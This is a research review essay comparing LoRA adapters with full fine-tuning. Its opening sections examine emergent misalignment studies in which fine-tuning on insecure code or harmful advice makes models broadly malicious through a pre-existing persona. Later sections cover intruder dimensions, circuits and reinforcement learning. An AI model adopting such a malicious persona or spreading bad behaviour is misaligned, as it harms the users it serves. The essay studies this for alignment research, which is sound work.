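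In the four-rank experiment, the smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, had misalignment rates of about 2 per cent or less at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. A simple shortage of capacity doesn't explain this, because an adapter of a given rank has fewer parameters in a smaller model, which should have made the effect stronger. Drake and Eberstadt found that moving the 7-billion-parameter model towards its persona hardly changed the error on insecure code, so adopting the persona may not have been a shortcut to fitting that code. The model did have the persona, since full fine-tuning on medical advice gave it a misalignment rate of 24 per cent. A smaller model may not recognise the code as insecure, and so may not associate it with malice.

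These exceptions limit what we can conclude from other comparisons. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, whose 2026 study found the general solution more stable and efficient than the narrow one, also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. But Drake and Eberstadt point out that this comparison used a 14-billion-parameter model and openly harmful text. On their account, both methods should misalign a model trained on such data, so similar results there would not contradict the gap they found between the methods for insecure code at 32 billion parameters.

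An adapter trained on insecure code is a less reliable guide to what full fine-tuning does than one trained on harmful advice. In Qwen2.5-32B, the insecure-code adapter's latents could accurately explain a broad misalignment that full fine-tuning on the same data hardly produces. This is less of a concern for the rank-1 models that Turner and colleagues trained on harmful advice, since full fine-tuning on such data misaligns models too.

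### A peak at rank 1 or near rank 50

In both sweeps, misalignment was lower at the highest ranks than at its peak. Below rank 50, however, FAR.AI found misalignment rising over much of the range where Drake and Eberstadt found it falling.

| | FAR.AI | Drake and Eberstadt |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Ranks | 18, from 2 to 512 | 1, 8, 32 and 64 |
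| Seeds per rank | 3 | 1 |
| Misalignment | Around 2%, highest near rank 50 | 10.4% at rank 1, falling to 1.3% at rank 64 |

FAR.AI's peak could be partly noise, since the rates are around 2 per cent and most of the effect comes from two questions. Drake and Eberstadt's decline is much larger, but they did not repeat their runs. The models also differ. The Coder version was trained on far more code, so it may need fewer new directions to learn insecure code, or may less often answer in prose that a judge can call misaligned. The prompt format matters as well, since Drake and Eberstadt found 4.8 per cent misalignment with the plain format they trained in and 2.1 per cent with the model's usual chat format.

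Another possible explanation is that the low-rank adapters in FAR.AI's sweep had not learned enough. Turner and colleagues used stronger settings than usual for their single rank-1 adapter. If FAR.AI used the original learning rate and scaling at every rank, its smallest adapters might have changed the model too little to cause misalignment. That would produce the rising part of the curve even if adapters of every rank were learning the same thing.

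Rank is difficult to vary on its own. Rao and colleagues, for example, used a scaling constant α of 256 for a rank-1 adapter and 64 for rank-32 adapters. Under the standard α/r rule, this multiplies the product BA by 256 for the rank-1 adapter and by 2 for the rank-32 adapters. The rank-1 adapter also had twice the learning rate and modified one matrix instead of all the usual ones. Any difference between the two setups could come from these settings rather than from rank.

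Drake and Eberstadt used a variant of LoRA that divides α by √r instead of r, which is meant to keep the size of the update similar across ranks. With α fixed at 64, the multiplier would be 64 at rank 1 and 8 at rank 64. Their measurements suggest that the sizes did stay similar. The drift had a length of 88 at rank 1 and about 79 at rank 32 (the reported projection divided by its cosine). A much larger change therefore doesn't explain why the rank-1 model was more misaligned.

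An experiment could resolve the conflict by training both models at the same ranks with several seeds, tuning the learning rate separately for each rank, and comparing adapters that reach the same error on unseen insecure code. If rank 1 still produced the most misalignment, the difference would have to come from what the adapters had learned rather than how much they had learned.

### A persona found before any fine-tuning

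*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) avoids one weakness of Drake and Eberstadt's method by finding the persona before any harmful training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Since the answers were identical, any difference in activations had to come from the description. Nadaf kept the four strongest directions of difference for each of four subjects: code, medicine, finance and sport. These sets overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

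Removing these directions from the activations throughout LoRA training on harmful advice reduced misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random ones left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. This strongly supports the idea that fine-tuning amplifies something already present. It is less clear what the directions represent, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice itself. The model may need them to play any bad character, not only to spread bad behaviour to new subjects.

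One of Nadaf's results also makes the weight measurements harder to interpret. Preventing the weights from changing along the persona directions had almost no effect on misalignment, which was 26.6 per cent with the restriction and 26.7 per cent without it. A weight change can therefore amplify the persona without writing along its direction, probably because later computation converts one direction into another. Similarly, the write direction of Soligo and colleagues' rank-1 adapter was almost perpendicular to the persona direction. The 3.7-fold concentration in Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA models is consistent with amplification. The near-chance value in their fully fine-tuned models doesn't rule amplification out, and those models' low misalignment rate is better evidence against it.

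Nadaf's study can't test the capacity explanation, since it used only LoRA, on a single 14-billion-parameter model. Insecure code had little effect at that size. It led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the same code presented as teaching material. But the method for finding the persona would work equally well at 32 billion parameters. Researchers could measure the drift of LoRA and full fine-tuning against directions from the untouched model. This would show whether the gap between the two methods remains when neither has helped to define the persona.

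## Low-rank and full fine-tuning compared in weights and circuits

Training a low-rank adapter on insecure code misaligned a model, while full fine-tuning on the same data left the model almost unaffected. That result comes from one unusual dataset and a few models. Other researchers, mostly interested in efficiency and forgetting, have compared the two methods on ordinary tasks such as arithmetic and text classification.

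### Three separate claims

An adapter can match full fine-tuning on a benchmark without showing what full fine-tuning does. A small change may be enough for the task even if full fine-tuning makes a different change and the two models behave differently on new inputs.

Suppose a model sets how much step-by-step working to show by computing w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures how mathematical a question is and x₂ measures how much it looks like an exam question. Both weights start at zero. In the training data, x₁ always equals x₂, and the right output is 2x₁. An adapter that can change only w₁ learns the weights (2, 0). Full fine-tuning by gradient descent ends at (1, 1), because the two inputs are always equal and so both weights move equally.

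| Question | (x₁, x₂) | Adapter's output | Full fine-tuning's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical exam question | (3, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Mathematical question in casual prose | (3, 0) | 6 | 3 |
| History exam question | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |

Both models fit the training data perfectly, but the description "shows its working on mathematical questions" would be right for the adapter and wrong for the full fine-tune. The models would agree on any new question where x₁ equals x₂, even though they learned different weights, so similar behaviour on new inputs doesn't show that the weight changes were the same either.

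### Singular vectors and intruder dimensions

One way to compare the changes is to look at how each kind of training alters the main axes of a weight matrix. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads the input along v, writes along u and has a strength σ, called its singular value. The u vectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v vectors. If the strengths all differ, the matrix determines each piece's vectors up to a sign, so they aren't arbitrary in the way LoRA's factors are.

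Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. After full fine-tuning, each of the strongest singular vectors still closely resembled one from the original matrix. LoRA often added strong singular vectors that resembled none of the originals, and the paper calls these intruder dimensions. To count them, the researchers took the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix and counted those whose cosine similarity with every original singular vector was below a chosen threshold. They then added up the counts across all the matrices.

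A vector can be unlike every member of a set that spans the whole space, because it can overlap slightly with all of them. In 4,096 dimensions, its highest similarity to any of them can be as low as 1/64.

As a small example, a 4-by-4 matrix with 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the coordinate axes as its singular vectors. Suppose we add a rank-1 update whose input and output directions are both (½, ½, ½, ½). At strength 1, the top singular vector barely turns and has a similarity of 0.95 with the first axis. At strength 10, the update dominates, and the new top vector has a similarity of at most 0.58 with any axis. This is close to the minimum, since every vector in four dimensions has a similarity of at least 0.5 with some axis, ignoring sign.

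Shuttleworth and colleagues studied RoBERTa-base, a small model they trained on six classification tasks, and versions of LLaMA2-7B that others had trained on mathematics or code. They found intruders at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to 256 in LLaMA2, but none in a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any among the top ten vectors. But when they looked beyond the top ten, LoRA and full fine-tuning on code had similar numbers of intruders, perhaps because code differs so much from ordinary text.

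Intruders may disappear at high rank partly because A moves less during training, and not only because of the rank itself. In the main RoBERTa experiments, the scaling constant α rose with rank and the learning rate fell to compensate, from 0.0012 at rank 1 to about 0.00002 at rank 64. The larger α kept the early updates about the same size, but the lower learning rate left A closer to its random starting values. Freezing A altogether sharply reduced the number of intruders. With α fixed at 8, every rank produced intruders.

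### What shrinking an intruder does

Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting by how much worse a model became at predicting text like its original training data. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting. For LLaMA2 it was 0.59. To test for a causal link, they took the strongest intruder in each fine-tuned matrix and changed its strength:

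W + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ to 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The table shows relative changes in test accuracy and in the forgetting that fine-tuning caused.

| Model, task and rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions, 8 | 0.0% | −33.2% | −1.6% | −50.6% |
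| RoBERTa, logical entailment, 1 | −0.6% | −11.0% | −8.3% | −14.5% |
| LLaMA2, mathematics, 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| LLaMA2, mathematics, 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |

Shrinking the intruders slightly reduces forgetting with little loss of performance on the fine-tuned task. Shrinking them a lot can hurt that performance badly at low rank, so the intruders there also hold part of what the model learned. In a control on RoBERTa, shrinking original singular vectors of similar strength increased forgetting, which shows that weakening just any strong direction doesn't produce the benefit. But weakening the whole adapter would also move the model back towards its base, and at rank 1 the intruder is close to being the whole adapter. Shrinking the whole adapter uniformly would be a better control.

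Intruders also can't explain why LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, since full fine-tuning has almost none and so must forget in some other way. Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA learned less and forgot less when trained on mathematics and code, possibly only because it changed the model less. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA still forgot less when both methods reached the same accuracy, although it forgot more at high learning rates.

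The order reversed when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in succession, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. LoRA lost earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning did, and intruder dimensions from each task accumulated. So even with ordinary classification, models that score equally well on the task they just learned can differ considerably on others.

### Why full fine-tuning has so few intruders

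In the small example, the update created an intruder at strength 10 but not at strength 1. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate roughly where the change should happen in a real matrix. From the singular values of the original matrix, they compute a critical strength θ for an update in a single direction. The adapter should then produce an intruder once someone multiplies it by

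s* = θ / (γσ₁)

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of BA and γ is the usual constant α/r. If θ is 6 and the adapter's strongest direction has strength 3 after scaling, s* is 2, so the adapter would have to double in strength. An s* below 1 predicts that the adapter already has an intruder.

Across 18 adapters, Xie and Alanwar's formula predicted a value within a factor of two of the measured one for 82 per cent of matrices. Using each adapter's median measured value for all its matrices does equally well, but that method requires the measurements first and gives the same value for every matrix in an adapter. The formula also separated matrices with intruders from those without fairly well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

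The calculation also explains the contrast with full fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning spread its change over roughly 350 to 385 directions per matrix, and the strongest new direction typically had less than 1 per cent of the critical strength. A LoRA adapter has to fit a comparable change into far fewer directions, so some of them are more likely to exceed the critical strength.

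However, LoRA doesn't always produce intruders. With rank-256 adapters, they appeared in 91 per cent of Mistral-7B's matrices but in none of OLMo-2-7B's. Halving the learning rate reduced Mistral's share to 27 per cent, and the model scored at least as well on school mathematics. We can therefore infer little about what an adapter has learned from the number of intruders, since it can change greatly while the task, rank and score stay much the same.

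Xie and Alanwar also tested whether the matrices above the threshold cause the damage. They strengthened the adapter in either those matrices or the others, adding the same total change in each case. In Mistral, strengthening the matrices above the threshold ruined the model's predictions of ordinary text, while strengthening the others did far less harm. In Qwen and Llama, the harm differed by a factor of only about 1.5. Weakening Mistral's whole adapter uniformly reduced forgetting about as well as setting a separate limit for each matrix, which fits the simpler explanation that a weaker adapter forgets less.

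*VeFA* (2025) objects to comparing singular vectors by cosine similarity, because reordering a network's hidden units can change these vectors without changing what the network computes. This problem matters less when both models are fine-tuned from the same base, since a short fine-tune is unlikely to reorder the units.

### Similar circuit changes on arithmetic

Two updates with different singular vectors might still use the same parts of the model. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared circuits during LoRA and full fine-tuning, mainly on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. The model was initially bad at all the tasks, which were addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, continuing number sequences, finding least common multiples, and evaluating linear functions. For sums with numbers up to 300, its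 accuracy rose from 18.3 per cent to 79.2 per cent with full fine-tuning and 80.5 per cent with rank-32 LoRA.

A node in these circuits is an attention head or an MLP, and an edge is a connection that carries one node's output to another. The researchers score edges much as Masiak and colleagues scored adapter latents, using pairs of prompts that differ, for example, only in a plus sign changed to a minus. The circuit consists of the highest-scoring 5 per cent of edges. They repeat the search at several points during training and compute a change rate for nodes and for edges:

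change rate = average number that enter or leave between checkpoints / number in the initial circuit

If a circuit starts with 100 edges and 30, 20 and 10 of them change between successive checkpoints, the change rate is 20 per cent.

In the three tasks Wang and colleagues highlight, edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes, and the changes became smaller as accuracy improved. Full fine-tuning showed the same trends as LoRA. They conclude that both methods can create new circuits, mostly by rewiring existing components.

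But the trends would look alike even if the circuits were different. Suppose both methods start with the same 100 edges and each replaces 40 of them. LoRA might drop edges 1 to 40 while full fine-tuning drops edges 41 to 80. Their change rates would be identical, yet the finished circuits would share only 20 of the original edges and perhaps none of the new ones. Edges also change faster than nodes under both methods, but almost any rewiring of a densely connected circuit would produce this pattern, because a node leaves the circuit only when it loses its last edge.

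Wang and colleagues compared tasks with a better measure, the number of top edges that two circuits share. The circuit for addition and subtraction shared 357 of its top 1,000 edges with the circuit for multiplication and division. They do not report this number for LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same task. That comparison would need a baseline, such as the overlap between two LoRA runs with different seeds, because circuit searches often find several circuits that work.

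The circuit changes did help to choose where to train. Giving more rank to the five layers whose edges had changed most raised accuracy on the same sums to 82.7 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent when five random layers were given more rank. This suggests that the edge scores measure something relevant to learning, though the selected layers also had a higher learning rate than the rest.

### When LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning

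*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of performance. It covers Llama 3 and Qwen3 models fine-tuned at ranks from 1 to 512, with the learning rate tuned separately for each condition. On instruction-following and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning reduced the training error at almost the same rate. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, probably because they ran out of capacity.

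LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when each training step used a large batch of examples, and raising the rank didn't help. Adapting only the attention matrices worked worse than adapting only the MLPs, even with the same number of trainable parameters, and adapting both was no better than adapting the MLPs alone.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so many comparisons may put one method at a disadvantage. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.06 percentage points at classifying unsafe prompts, averaged over 15 seeds per method. But at the learning rates chosen in advance, LoRA scored 3.4 points below its best validation result and full fine-tuning only 0.2 points below, a difference larger than the gap between the methods.

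### Why rank 1 can be enough for reinforcement learning

In Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning experiments, even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on mathematics. Thinking Machines used Llama-3.1-8B for the main tests because Qwen's developers had already trained their models on data that improves mathematical performance, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B, LoRA and full fine-tuning also performed similarly on competition problems outside the training set, and both models learned to backtrack and check their work.

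Thinking Machines had expected this because rewards contain little information. In supervised training, every token of an example answer provides information. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answer itself and the reward indicates only whether it was right, which is at most one bit. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each therefore supplies at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store them.

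This is a good argument that a small change can be sufficient. It doesn't show that full fine-tuning makes a small change, because a dense update can spread the same information over many directions, as in the nearly full-rank updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found. Zhu and colleagues report that full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning barely alters the singular values and rotates the strongest singular vectors only slightly, even in multi-turn tool-use tasks.

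*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) gives an example of a small weight change that was sufficient but differed from the one full fine-tuning made. The strongest rank-1 component of each weight change was enough for most of the improvement in reasoning, but only after the researchers scaled it up. Full fine-tuning had produced a weaker version of that component alongside many others. The paper links the other components to safety and robustness, which a mathematics benchmark wouldn't measure.

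*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trains far fewer parameters than a rank-1 adapter would. Its adapter, TinyLoRA, takes the strongest singular directions of each weight matrix and recombines them using fixed random matrices. It trains only the coefficients on those random matrices, and many layers can share them. With 13 trained parameters, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 per cent on GSM8K, while supervised training reached 83. In another of the paper's set-ups, the untrained model already scored 88.2, so part of the gain may have come from adjusting to the test's format.

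The influence of the starting model is clearer on harder problems. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The full fine-tuning results come from an earlier study.

| Model | Before training | 196 numbers | About 100,000 numbers | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 43.7 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

The same 196 numbers recover 87 per cent of full fine-tuning's gain in the first model and 29 per cent in the second. The first had already learned to follow instructions, so it may have needed less new behaviour. When a small change is enough, it is therefore evidence of how little a particular model had to learn for a particular test, and it does not necessarily measure the complexity of reasoning.

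### Whether a successful constraint reveals the model's geometry

An adapter's structure can also serve as a hypothesis about the model. For example, if training works well when the update can only rotate existing directions, the model's useful information may lie in the angles between them. On this view, adapter benchmarks are experiments on the model's internal geometry, and a constraint that lowers accuracy only slightly probably matches how the model organises its computation.

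The idea is reasonable, but most benchmark comparisons can't support it. PiSSA starts LoRA from the strongest singular vectors of the original matrix instead of random values. Its developers reported about 10 per cent better accuracy on GSM8K, which seemed to show that those directions are especially useful. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that 46 of 64 earlier studies of LoRA variants had used a fixed learning rate. They then tuned PiSSA, eight other variants and ordinary LoRA separately, on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. The best scores were within 1 to 2 per cent of one another.

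On the smallest model, PiSSA's best learning rate was a tenth of LoRA's. Lee and colleagues trace this to the training error, which curves more sharply around PiSSA's starting point and so requires smaller steps. PiSSA's original advantage may therefore have come from the choice of learning rate. Equal scores remove the main evidence that the singular vectors are special, though they don't prove that the vectors are unimportant.

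A constrained adapter's success shows only that at least one good solution satisfies the constraint. It doesn't show that the model itself is organised according to that constraint, since low-rank, sparse and orthogonal adapters can all succeed on similar tasks, as can training a random few per cent of the weights. A failure can be more informative if the training was well tuned. Attention-only LoRA fell short even with as many parameters as MLP-only LoRA, which suggests that the missing improvement required changes to the MLPs.

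Even then, the result applies to a particular combination of model, task and training method. Zhu and colleagues argue that adapters aligned with a matrix's strongest directions work well in supervised training but poorly in reinforcement learning. If they are right, the model's geometry alone can't explain why these adapters succeed in supervised training.

A better test would compare a structured constraint with a random one of the same size, tune both, and evaluate them on inputs unlike the training data. If the structured constraint still performed better, it would be much harder to attribute the result to easier optimisation. Even then, the weight change might not be readable. For example, TinyLoRA builds on the model's own singular directions and can work with only 13 numbers, but each number's effect depends on the random matrices it multiplies.
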